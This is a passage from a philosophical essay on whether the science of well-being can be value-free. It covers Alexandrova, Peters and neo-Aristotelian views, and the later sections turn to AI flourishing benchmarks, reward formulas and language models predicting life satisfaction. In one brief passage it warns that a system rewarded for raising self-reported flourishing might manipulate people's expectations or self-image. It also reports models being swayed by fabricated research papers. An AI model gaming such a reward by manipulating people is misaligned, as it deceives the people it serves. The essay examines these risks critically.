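A mixed claim need not be circular. Researchers who identify well-being with life satisfaction have made a value judgment, but they could still discover that commuters are as satisfied as everyone else. The strict Aristotelian, by contrast, could never discover a sociopath who was doing well. Every measure rules out something. As Alexandrova points out, a life-satisfaction questionnaire can't detect someone who is doing well but complains constantly, and a measure of pleasant feelings can't detect a tortured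 artist whose life is going well. A study is circular if its definition rules out the result that would count against its conclusion. Alexandrova quotes Elizabeth Anderson's requirement that a research design leave "a fair possibility" that the evidence will disconfirm the hypothesis.

The opposing view goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished appraising something by an ideal from estimating how far it has the features the ideal calls for. A vet can estimate that an animal meets the agreed definition of anaemia without judging that anaemia is bad. Following Nagel, scientists could turn every mixed claim into a conditional, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it". They would then be committed only to the connection, not to the value judgment after the "if".

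Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which idea of well-being goes after the "if". Researchers could use their community's idea, but people in one community disagree. They could study every idea, but there are too many, including some that identify well-being with knowledge of God or a meditative state. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers and voters. She thinks this last option wastes what scientists know. Some researchers have learned something about what is good by learning facts. Developmental psychologists regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how institutions affected orphans. Researchers on divorce came to see it as a chance for personal growth as well as a loss because they had studied its consequences.

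This should appeal to neo-Aristotelians, because the judgment about orphans closely resembles "human children are raised with affectionate care". Nobody derived it from a neutral list of facts, but it wasn't simply a prejudice the researchers brought with them either.

Alexandrova admits that mixed claims are dangerous. Scientists may impose a view of well-being on people who have good reason to reject it, or may not notice that they have made a value judgment at all. She proposes that they:

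1. state the value judgments in their methods and measures
2. check whether the finding holds on rival views of well-being
3. if it doesn't, let the people concerned deliberate about which measure to use

Her example of public involvement is the British statistics office, which asked the whole country between 2010 and 2012 what its measure of national well-being should include. For harder choices, she suggests meetings at which scholars, researchers, officials and a representative sample of those affected hear the case for each option and try to agree. In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian report taking a similar approach with the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us to define "thriving". They criticize researchers who call life satisfaction a democratic measure because it lets people judge their own lives, but who never ask those people whether they accept it.

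Lorraine Besser, who proposed psychological health as a standard for human lives when writing as Besser-Jones, thinks this procedure may settle controversies too soon. In her review of Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, she finds the procedure practical but notes that it gives philosophy a fairly small part once a controversy goes to consultation.

A neo-Aristotelian has a deeper reason to be dissatisfied. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova says that the objectivity of this science depends on handling value judgments openly and being able to justify them to the public, rather than on finding the true theory of well-being. That is a sensible standard for a government department, but if Foot is right, there are truths about how human beings live well, and a community can deliberate fairly and still get them wrong. Alexandrova also says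 that the result deserves the trust of those "whose views are admissible in a democracy". Callicles would see the procedure as another restraint on the strong, since he thinks the weak invented such rules to keep them in check.

### Peters and the conditional

In *Values in science*, Uwe Peters (2020) argues that restating mixed claims as conditionals has no drawbacks. If people in a community disagree about well-being, scientists can use the majority's idea of it or report how many people hold each idea. They can choose a view to study simply because nobody has examined it yet, so they don't have to study every view or decide which is most plausible. Peters also thinks the division of labour needn't waste scientists' knowledge of values. If psychologists know better than others what is good for orphans, philosophers and voters who ignore them are doing their own job badly.

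Peters also denies that mixed claims make science value-laden in a special way. In his view, scientists may define their terms before the scientific work begins, and choosing to study life satisfaction rather than happiness is much like any other choice of topic. He argues that conditionals also address the dangers that worry Alexandrova, because a scientist who writes "if well-being is life satisfaction" in her conclusions can hardly overlook the assumption and isn't telling anyone to accept it. Peters credits Alexandrova with drawing attention to a real fault, since many researchers still leave their assumptions unstated.

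He seems right that the data are the same either way. Stating a claim as a conditional can also make circularity easier to spot, though it doesn't remove it. For example, "If flourishing includes good character, then people of good character have more of one part of flourishing" is true, but no survey is needed to establish it.

Peters is less convincing about how research works in practice. Alexandrova argues that researchers keep making value judgments after they have settled on a definition, for example when they decide whether to interview divorced people for a few months or for many years. A full conditional about the flourishing score would have to mention the six domains, the equal weights, the reliance on self-report and the length of the follow-up. Researchers could include all of that, but newspapers and officials would leave most of it out.

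### What a neo-Aristotelian loses

Suppose researchers establish only the conditional about some trait F. To get from there to a conclusion about flourishing, a neo-Aristotelian needs a further premise:

- If flourishing is what this questionnaire measures, F promotes flourishing.
- Flourishing is what this questionnaire measures.
- Therefore, F promotes flourishing.

The data support only the first line. Callicles can accept it, reject the second and offer his own conditional about power. Thompson's rule about defects needs an unconditional statement about the human being, which no list of conditionals contains. Parents also need more than conditionals, because they have to raise their daughter one way or another.

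Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, gives a further reason to want more than conditionals. She imagines social workers who say an expectant mother has "well-being" if she has enough money and people to support her. This is useful shorthand, because mothers without these things tend to do badly. But Hawkins argues that people can criticize such a standard only if they keep the idea of a life that is good for someone all things considered. Otherwise they may come to think that well-being is just money and support. VanderWeele relies on a similar idea when he denies that the self-contented mafia boss is flourishing.

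The loss is smaller for a neo-Aristotelian who has other reasons for the second line, or who needs only a weaker version of it. Few people doubt that health is part of living well. If the second line is only that the questionnaire measures part of flourishing, the conclusion is that F promotes part of flourishing. This weaker conclusion can still support the claim that F plays a part in how human beings reach their ends.

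### Outcomes that rivals accept

Researchers can avoid the dispute over definitions by using outcomes that everyone counts as good, such as survival and freedom from depression. This is how Alexandrova checks a claim against rival views, a test she says gives the claim objectivity "on the cheap". In her example, a good measure of child well-being picks out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, so people with quite different theories of well-being can accept it.

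The forgiveness trial meets this standard fairly well, because people can regard fewer symptoms of depression as an improvement without thinking forgiveness is a virtue. Even someone who rejects conventional morality, as Callicles does, would have to admit that the exercise benefited the participants.

Many findings depend on the measure used. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improved people's evaluations of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions. Kahneman and others later found that for most people happiness does keep rising with income, so researchers may revise contrasts like this one. But as long as two measures give different results, choosing one of them also means choosing a conclusion about how money affects well-being.

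The outcomes that everyone accepts as good are also too few to identify the virtues. Cowardice may well help a soldier survive, and the Germans who refused to cooperate with the Nazis would have lived longer if they had been less brave. Callicles and Foot can agree that survival is good and still disagree about what is worth dying for. Data on survival and depression can show that a trait has certain benefits or harms, but not how much these should count.

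### Agreement between lists

A defender of the flourishing score could instead point out that researchers with different theories have drawn up similar lists. But wide agreement with VanderWeele's list is to be expected, because the Harvard researchers say in material from the Templeton World Charity Foundation that they chose goals people in all traditions seek.

Agreement between researchers who worked separately would be stronger evidence. Close relationships appear in VanderWeele's domains, in the three needs of self-determination theory and in Ryff's six factors. Character appears much less consistently. Ryff has no factor for it, and beneficence didn't qualify as a basic need in self-determination theory. VanderWeele's complaint that other measures omit virtue is further evidence that the lists disagree where a neo-Aristotelian would most like them to agree.

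Even the agreement about relationships is not independent, because Ryff and VanderWeele have both read Aristotle, and psychologists read one another. A better test would start with open conversations in societies that have had little contact with this literature, to see whether people who had never heard of the six domains came up with similar ones.

### No neutral starting point

Hursthouse would question why anyone expects the measures to be free of ethical assumptions. In *On Virtue Ethics*, she denies that people can justify their ethical beliefs from a neutral position outside them. She borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people revising their beliefs to sailors repairing a ship at sea, who can replace any plank but must stand on the others while they do it. On this view, researchers who use their idea of a good life to design a questionnaire are relying on ethical beliefs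 they already hold, as everyone must when justifying an ethical belief.

The measurement of temperature offers some support for this. Alexandrova and Haybron compare validation, at its best, with the way scientists came to measure temperature. According to recent philosophical accounts, scientists developed the concept of temperature and the method of measuring it at the same time, using each to correct the other. The first thermometer makers had no trustworthy thermometer to test theirs against, so they began with what felt hot and cold and built instruments that roughly agreed with those feelings. Later they trusted the instruments over the feelings. For example, lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in snow, but a thermometer shows that the water is only lukewarm.

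Results from a flourishing questionnaire could correct its makers' assumptions in the same way, provided the makers are willing to revise them. Researchers who think that everyone needs to marry could learn from the Indian and Tanzanian data that they had generalized too quickly. But people who began with different ideas about heat ended up with thermometers that gave matching readings, and flourishing research has not yet produced that kind of convergence. Neurath's image of rebuilding a ship at sea does not guarantee that Callicles, who starts from different values, will end up with a view anything like Foot's.

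Callicles can also defend a questionnaire about power by saying that we have to start from the values we hold and revise them as we go. Coherentism has the same problem. People who use this defence are revising honestly, rather than being stubborn, only if they sometimes give up a value they were attached to.

### The comparison with health

Health is also partly evaluative, and few people think this makes medicine unscientific. One of Alexandrova's examples of a mixed claim is that living in East Saint Louis harms health. Researchers can't show this without some view about which conditions of the body and mind are bad. Yet hardly anybody rejects the evidence that smoking causes lung disease just because the term "lung disease" implies that breathing easily is good.

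Medicine can rely on value judgments because nearly everyone, including patients, shares the core ones. Where patients might disagree, researchers often ask them. Alexandrova notes that adults with diabetes and British people with Parkinson's disease have separate measures of well-being, and that consulting patients is a large part of developing such scales. The comparison with medicine therefore supports flourishing research best where the value judgment is about as uncontroversial as a medical one, such as judgments about pain, illness and depression.

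Medicine has also made the mistake that critics of flourishing research fear. American psychiatrists long classified homosexuality as a disorder. Their evidence looked good because many of the gay men they saw were unhappy, but most of these men had come to them as patients. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported a study of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in treatment. Experts who read the men's psychological tests without knowing which men were gay couldn't tell the two groups apart. The American Psychiatric Association dropped the diagnosis in 1973, after years of protest as well as research. Hooker found that the gay men met the psychiatrists' own standard of mental health, so she didn't need a value-free standard to challenge the diagnosis.

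That example is an encouraging sign that evidence can correct a false judgment of natural defect. The correction worked because the psychiatrists' tests didn't count heterosexuality as part of good adjustment. If they had, every gay man would have automatically scored lower, just as anyone who gives a low answer on character automatically gets a lower flourishing score.

The comparison with medicine is weakest for virtue. A sick doctor can recognize illness as well as a healthy one, but Aristotelians think that people need some good character to recognize good character. A callous researcher might therefore design a questionnaire that reflects their callousness and find nothing wrong with it.

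### If cruelty raised scores

Suppose a ten-year study found that managers who humiliate their staff come to flourish more than similar managers who don't. Suppose also that the result holds in most countries with the character questions left out, and that nobody can find a hidden factor that explains it.

Most researchers would first look for a mistake, which is reasonable with any surprising result. But if they would have checked the opposite result less carefully, the published evidence will favour kindness whatever the truth is. If they found no mistake, hardly any would conclude that managers ought to humiliate people. Some would revise the measure, perhaps by interviewing the staff as well. Others would keep the measure and say that cruelty is wrong even though it benefits the manager.

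A milder case is the link that VanderWeele and colleagues report between childhood abuse and later volunteering, giving and helping. If the link were causal, a researcher who measured good character by such behaviour alone would have to report that abuse improves character. People would rightly object that she had chosen a poor measure, or that no such improvement could justify hurting a child, but neither objection would come from her data.

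Holding on to the belief that cruelty is wrong is not dogmatic in itself, just as it is sensible to throw away a thermometer that reads higher in ice than in steam. But someone who would throw away any thermometer that read this way can't cite the ones he kept as evidence that steam is hotter than ice. Likewise, researchers who would discard any measure on which cruel people did well can't use the measure they kept as evidence that cruelty is bad for the cruel.

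Neo-Aristotelians can still use flourishing research on questions where they would accept either answer. Foot and Hursthouse could both accept, for example, that single people do as well as married ones, that forgiving a persistent offender usually harms the victim, or that a child with one devoted adult does not need another. Many researchers on the Global Flourishing Study already register their analyses in advance. They could also register which results would change their minds about human beings and which would lead them to change the questionnaire.

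## What an AI could and could not infer from flourishing data

The six domains that VanderWeele proposed for surveys now also appear in work on artificial intelligence. Developers can grade an AI model's answers by how well they support flourishing, make raising flourishing a system's goal, or give a system the survey data and let it draw conclusions about human beings. Only the third use could bear on whether neo-Aristotelians are right about human nature, but the first two show how easily the list of domains changes when people use it for a new purpose.

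### Grading a model's answers

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, published in July 2025, tests large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. Its sponsor, Gloo, calls itself "a leading technology platform for the faith ecosystem" in a press release, *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) adopted VanderWeele's six domains and added a seventh, faith and spirituality.

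Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing and not as one of its main components. They added faith to the benchmark because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people with a grounded faith and an active church tend to flourish more. But that finding fits VanderWeele's view just as well. Sleep is also associated with a better life, and the benchmark has no dimension for it. Their better reason is that millions of people consider faith essential to a flourishing life.

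The original test had 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had a fixed correct answer, and many of these came from existing exams. One character question describes a person who talked to their mother on the phone for a whole work shift and another who helped a friend escape from prison. The model has to identify which of them did something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. The questions without a fixed answer ask for advice, such as what to do after damaging a neighbour's valuable property.

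Other language models grade the advice. The researchers instruct each of them to act as an expert, such as a financial professional, and to apply a list of yes-or-no criteria. An answer about retirement savings that recommends talking to one's family can also earn a grade for relationships. Each dimension's score combines accuracy on the fixed questions with the grades for advice, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions:

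overall = (character × relationships × happiness × meaning × health × finances × faith)^(1/7)

Because the scores are multiplied, one low score lowers the total more than it would in the plain average that the GFS uses for people. The best of the 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72, with 88 for finances and 43 for faith. Without faith, the same formula would give it 78. Further testing of models could not show which total is right, because that depends on whether faith belongs on the list.

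A high score doesn't show that a model's users flourish. Hilliard and colleagues say that would require a long-term study. They also had not yet compared the grades with those of human experts.

The clearest evidence of how much the grading depends on values comes from a Christian version of the test. For Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Gloo's researchers kept the questions and the method of scoring but changed the criteria for judging the advice. The models they tested lost about 17 points on average. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, gives averages for 36 models under both sets of criteria:

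| Dimension | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 |
| Character | 70 | 61 |
| Health | 81 | 75 |

Health has the smallest gap, as one would expect if people with different outlooks agree more about health than about meaning. Skytland and colleagues infer that the models lean towards a secular worldview. That seems fair, but a Confucian or an Aristotelian could write criteria too, and would probably find gaps elsewhere. Skytland and colleagues accept that every such framework is normative for the people who adopt it.

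The scores are also unstable. The models averaged 35 for faith in the 2025 test and 80 in June 2026. The models tested were different, but Gloo had also cut the test to 807 questions and rebalanced it, so much of the rise may come from the new test. Between December 2025 and June 2026, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed character questions fell from 83 to 37 per cent, although Gloo had not changed the set-up. Gloo considers these questions a weak part of the test and plans to improve them.

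### Claims about human nature in advice on AI

*Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) applies the six domains more broadly. It discusses what language models tell people, how companies design products, how people use them, and how this affects human knowledge and human beings. It recommends flourishing benchmarks and cites Gloo's. VanderWeele discloses that Gloo has paid him consulting fees and that Harvard receives revenue from a licence agreement with the company.

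The two tests of a good answer can conflict. VanderWeele and Teubner want chatbots to send people back to friends, teachers or priests more often, but Gloo's original benchmark gave the lowest score to answers that were useless because they deferred to someone else. For example, VanderWeele might approve of a chatbot that only told a lonely user to ring his sister, but that answer might score zero on the benchmark.

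VanderWeele and Teubner also make claims about human nature. They think reasoning, creative work and relationships are part of flourishing itself, so people who hand these over to machines give up some of the good life. VanderWeele writes in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?* that the capacities for reason, relationship and transcendence "go to the heart of our human nature", and that people whose reasoning becomes weaker are flourishing less. This is very close to Thompson's rule: human beings reason, this person has become bad at it, so this person lacks something a human being should have.

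Foot would agree, but the claim doesn't come from flourishing scores. None of the twelve questions is about how well a person reasons. A man who let a chatbot make all his decisions could give the same answers about his happiness, purpose and friendships as before. VanderWeele and Teubner cite evidence that using AI can impair people's thinking, and they appeal to a long tradition that regards reason as distinctively human. The evidence helps show whether AI weakens reasoning, but the conclusion that weaker reasoning makes a life worse depends on something like that tradition.

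Some of VanderWeele and Teubner's other claims are easier to test. They expect companion chatbots to relieve loneliness for a while but damage relationships in the long run, and they want developers to stop making these chatbots. They also call for studies of short-term and long-term loneliness. If lonely people who used companion chatbots had more human friends five years later than similar people who didn't, VanderWeele and Teubner would have to revise their prediction, though they could still maintain that a chatbot is not a friend.

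### Flourishing as a target

In August 2026 researchers proposed a measure of whether an AI system is worth what it costs. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, call it Return on Flourishing:

Return on Flourishing = (flourishing afterwards − flourishing before) / resources invested

They also suggest building flourishing into what an AI system maximizes:

R = αΠ + βF

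Here Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods more abundant, they think β should approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the main objective.

F is a weighted sum over six dimensions, but they aren't VanderWeele's six:

| Domain | Global Flourishing Study | Flourishing AI Benchmark | Return on Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Yes | Yes | Within emotional well-being |
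| Health | Yes | Yes | Divided between physical and emotional well-being |
| Meaning | Yes | Yes | Within spiritual well-being |
| Character | Yes | Yes | Within spiritual well-being, as moral orientation |
| Relationships | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faith or spirituality | No | Yes | Yes, including non-religious forms |
| The planet | No | No | Yes |

For a neo-Aristotelian, the loss of character as a separate domain matters most. A person's justice now counts only as part of their spiritual well-being, alongside hope and inner peace. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* gives another list, which includes the community. Ruan and Teubner both work in the programme that produced the original domains, so the changes aren't due to outsiders misunderstanding it. A list that suits a survey of individuals may not suit decisions about technology, but an AI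 reading these lists could not assume that "flourishing" meant the same thing in each.

A weighted sum, like the plain average in the GFS, lets gains in one dimension offset losses in another, so Ruan and colleagues add conditions. For example, no important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. They imagine a firm where AI raises output by 15 per cent and reduces errors by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their jobs. The system would not pass automatically, even with a high weighted sum.

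Ruan and colleagues warn that their measure is not "a ready-made universal reward function". They haven't calibrated the weights or tried the framework in the field. The warning is justified, because a system rewarded for raising people's self-reported scores might persuade them to expect less of their friends or to think better of their own characters, which could be easier than improving their lives. Ruan and colleagues want to combine self-reports with other records, but they note that these can mislead too. More visits to a support service, for instance, may mean that people are struggling more or that they can get help more easily.

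### Coding well-being from tweets

Researchers also use language models to collect evidence about people. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) covers 2.6 billion tweets from the United States, sorted by language models according to what the tweets express about well-being. According to *Spatial Heterogeneity in Climate Risk and Human Flourishing* (2026), the researchers turned 46 questions from the GFS into short prompts for the model. *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026) explains the scoring. For each topic, a tweet gets 1 for a clear positive expression, −1 for a negative one, and 0 if the topic doesn't come up. A partial or ambiguous expression gets 0.5, so an ambiguous tweet about trust counts half as much as a clearly trusting one.

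*Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compares a version of the data covering about 10 billion tweets and 61 countries with two large surveys on mental well-being, religion and physical health. For each subject, it estimates one underlying factor from the tweets and another from the survey answers, then examines how closely the two match across countries. The indicators within each source fitted together well, but the match between tweets and surveys varied by subject and seemed closer where the two sets of indicators were more alike in meaning.

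Iacus and colleagues stress that tweets show what people express in public, not how common an experience is. The difference matters especially for character, which was not one of their three subjects. A man may visit a sick neighbour every evening and never mention it online, and someone may post about kindness every day to promote a business.

Even a close match would only weakly support VanderWeele's domains, because the model searches the tweets for topics that the researchers took from his colleagues' questionnaire. If people in Nairobi often wrote about honouring their ancestors, and no indicator covered it, the index would miss it. A more independent test would be to have a language model group the tweets by theme without a list, and then to compare those themes with the domains. The model might still be biased towards familiar themes, but it could find something VanderWeele left out.

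### Whether data correct what an AI learned from text

A language model forms a picture of human life from its training text before anyone gives it survey data. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested how accurate that picture is. They gave four models information about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as income, health, education and country, and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction, as reported on a ten-point scale in the World Values Survey.

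The models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to survey answers, but that advantage is a reason to think that data can improve on what a model learns from text.

The models made systematic errors. Three of the four gave too much weight to education, which had little association with satisfaction after accounting for income and other circumstances. All four gave too little weight to income and to feeling free to choose. In the survey, income mattered more in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted nearly the same pattern in both. Their predictions also varied too little between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, the survey averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it,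 while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models underestimated how satisfied Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are.

These results are good evidence that flourishing data can correct an AI's mistakes. The models' underrating of freedom is striking because self-determination theory treats a closely related experience as a basic need. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found that predictions improved substantially when they gave the models findings from underrepresented countries, although a gap remained. All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may be more accurate from the start.

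Another of their experiments is less reassuring. They invented characteristics, such as listening to unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and gave the models fabricated research papers that linked one to high life satisfaction and another to low. They tested the models on descriptions worded between the two. In three of the models, the predictions changed smoothly with the wording, and when the researchers reversed the fake findings, the predictions reversed too. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed a much weaker pattern that could have been due to chance.

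A model that good data can correct may also be easy to mislead with bad data. Wording is a particular risk in this subject because "flourishing" can refer either to what a survey measures or to living well as a human being in the neo-Aristotelian sense. A model that treats similar wording as similar meaning could read that married people have higher flourishing scores and conclude that marriage is part of human flourishing. People make the same mistake, but a model could repeat it across thousands of analyses.

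Even accurate survey data are much better at correcting an AI's beliefs about which things are correlated than its beliefs about which things matter. Much of the text a model learns from and most of the questionnaires come from the same educated, English-speaking world, so both may omit the same things. New answers can show that education matters less for satisfaction than the model predicted, but they can't show that the survey should have asked about honouring one's ancestors.

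### An AI with all the studies

If an AI system had all the data from these studies and could analyse them without the errors just described, it could do several things that human teams rarely have time for.

An AI could repeat each analysis with rival lists of the domains of flourishing. If people who suffered childhood abuse did worse on VanderWeele's domains, on the three psychological needs and on measures of illness alone, the finding would depend little on the choice of theory. If generous people did better only when the score included character, the result would mostly reflect the decision to count character as part of flourishing.

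An AI could also look for exceptions, such as the lower scores of married people in India and Tanzania, and check whether age, sex or schooling explained them. But a system that runs every possible analysis will find many patterns that are due to chance. The forgiveness study alone involves 1,288 comparisons, from 56 outcomes in 23 countries and territories. If forgiveness had no effect on any outcome, about 64 of these comparisons would still be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

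The AI should therefore register its predictions before it looks at the data. This is difficult for a language model because its training text may already include papers on the first two waves of the GFS, so its predictions about those waves could simply repeat results from those papers. The third wave would be a fairer test for a model trained before anyone published third-wave results. The AI could predict, for example, that the expected benefit of becoming more forgiving would appear in at least three-quarters of the countries.

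### The premise the data don't contain

None of this would be enough for the AI to infer from how common a trait is whether it is a defect. Imagine a trial in which half the participants let a chatbot make most of their decisions for a year. At the end they are happier and worry less than the other half, but they have become worse at weighing arguments. An AI could establish all of this. Their flourishing scores would be higher, but on VanderWeele's view of human nature they would be flourishing less in an important respect.

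To conclude that these participants now lack something a human being should have, the AI would need the premise that reasoning for oneself is part of living well as a human being. It couldn't get that premise from a larger trial, or from finding that most people reason for themselves or that those who do earn more. The AI could add the premise itself, but it would then be relying on an evaluative judgment as well as the data. The opposite conclusion, that the participants are simply better off, also requires an evaluative judgment, namely that worry and happiness are what count.

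A human researcher with the same data would also need a premise. She may have better grounds for it, because she knows from within, in Thompson's sense, what it is like to work something out for herself. But her experience comes from one life in one place, and someone whose parents made every decision for her might see no loss in the trial. The AI has descriptions of far more lives, but it has no life of its own to check them against, and the descriptions come disproportionately from people who write and go online.

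VanderWeele and Teubner suggest training language models to direct people towards the six domains. If developers did so and then asked the model whether these were the right domains, its agreement would be poor evidence that they were. A human researcher's upbringing shapes her judgment too, but her colleagues had different upbringings and can argue with her. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from a single copy.

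The AI could also ask the people in the trial whether they would rather have kept their judgment or their peace of mind. It should take their answers seriously, but these wouldn't settle the matter, because someone who has lost the habit of weighing arguments may not miss it.
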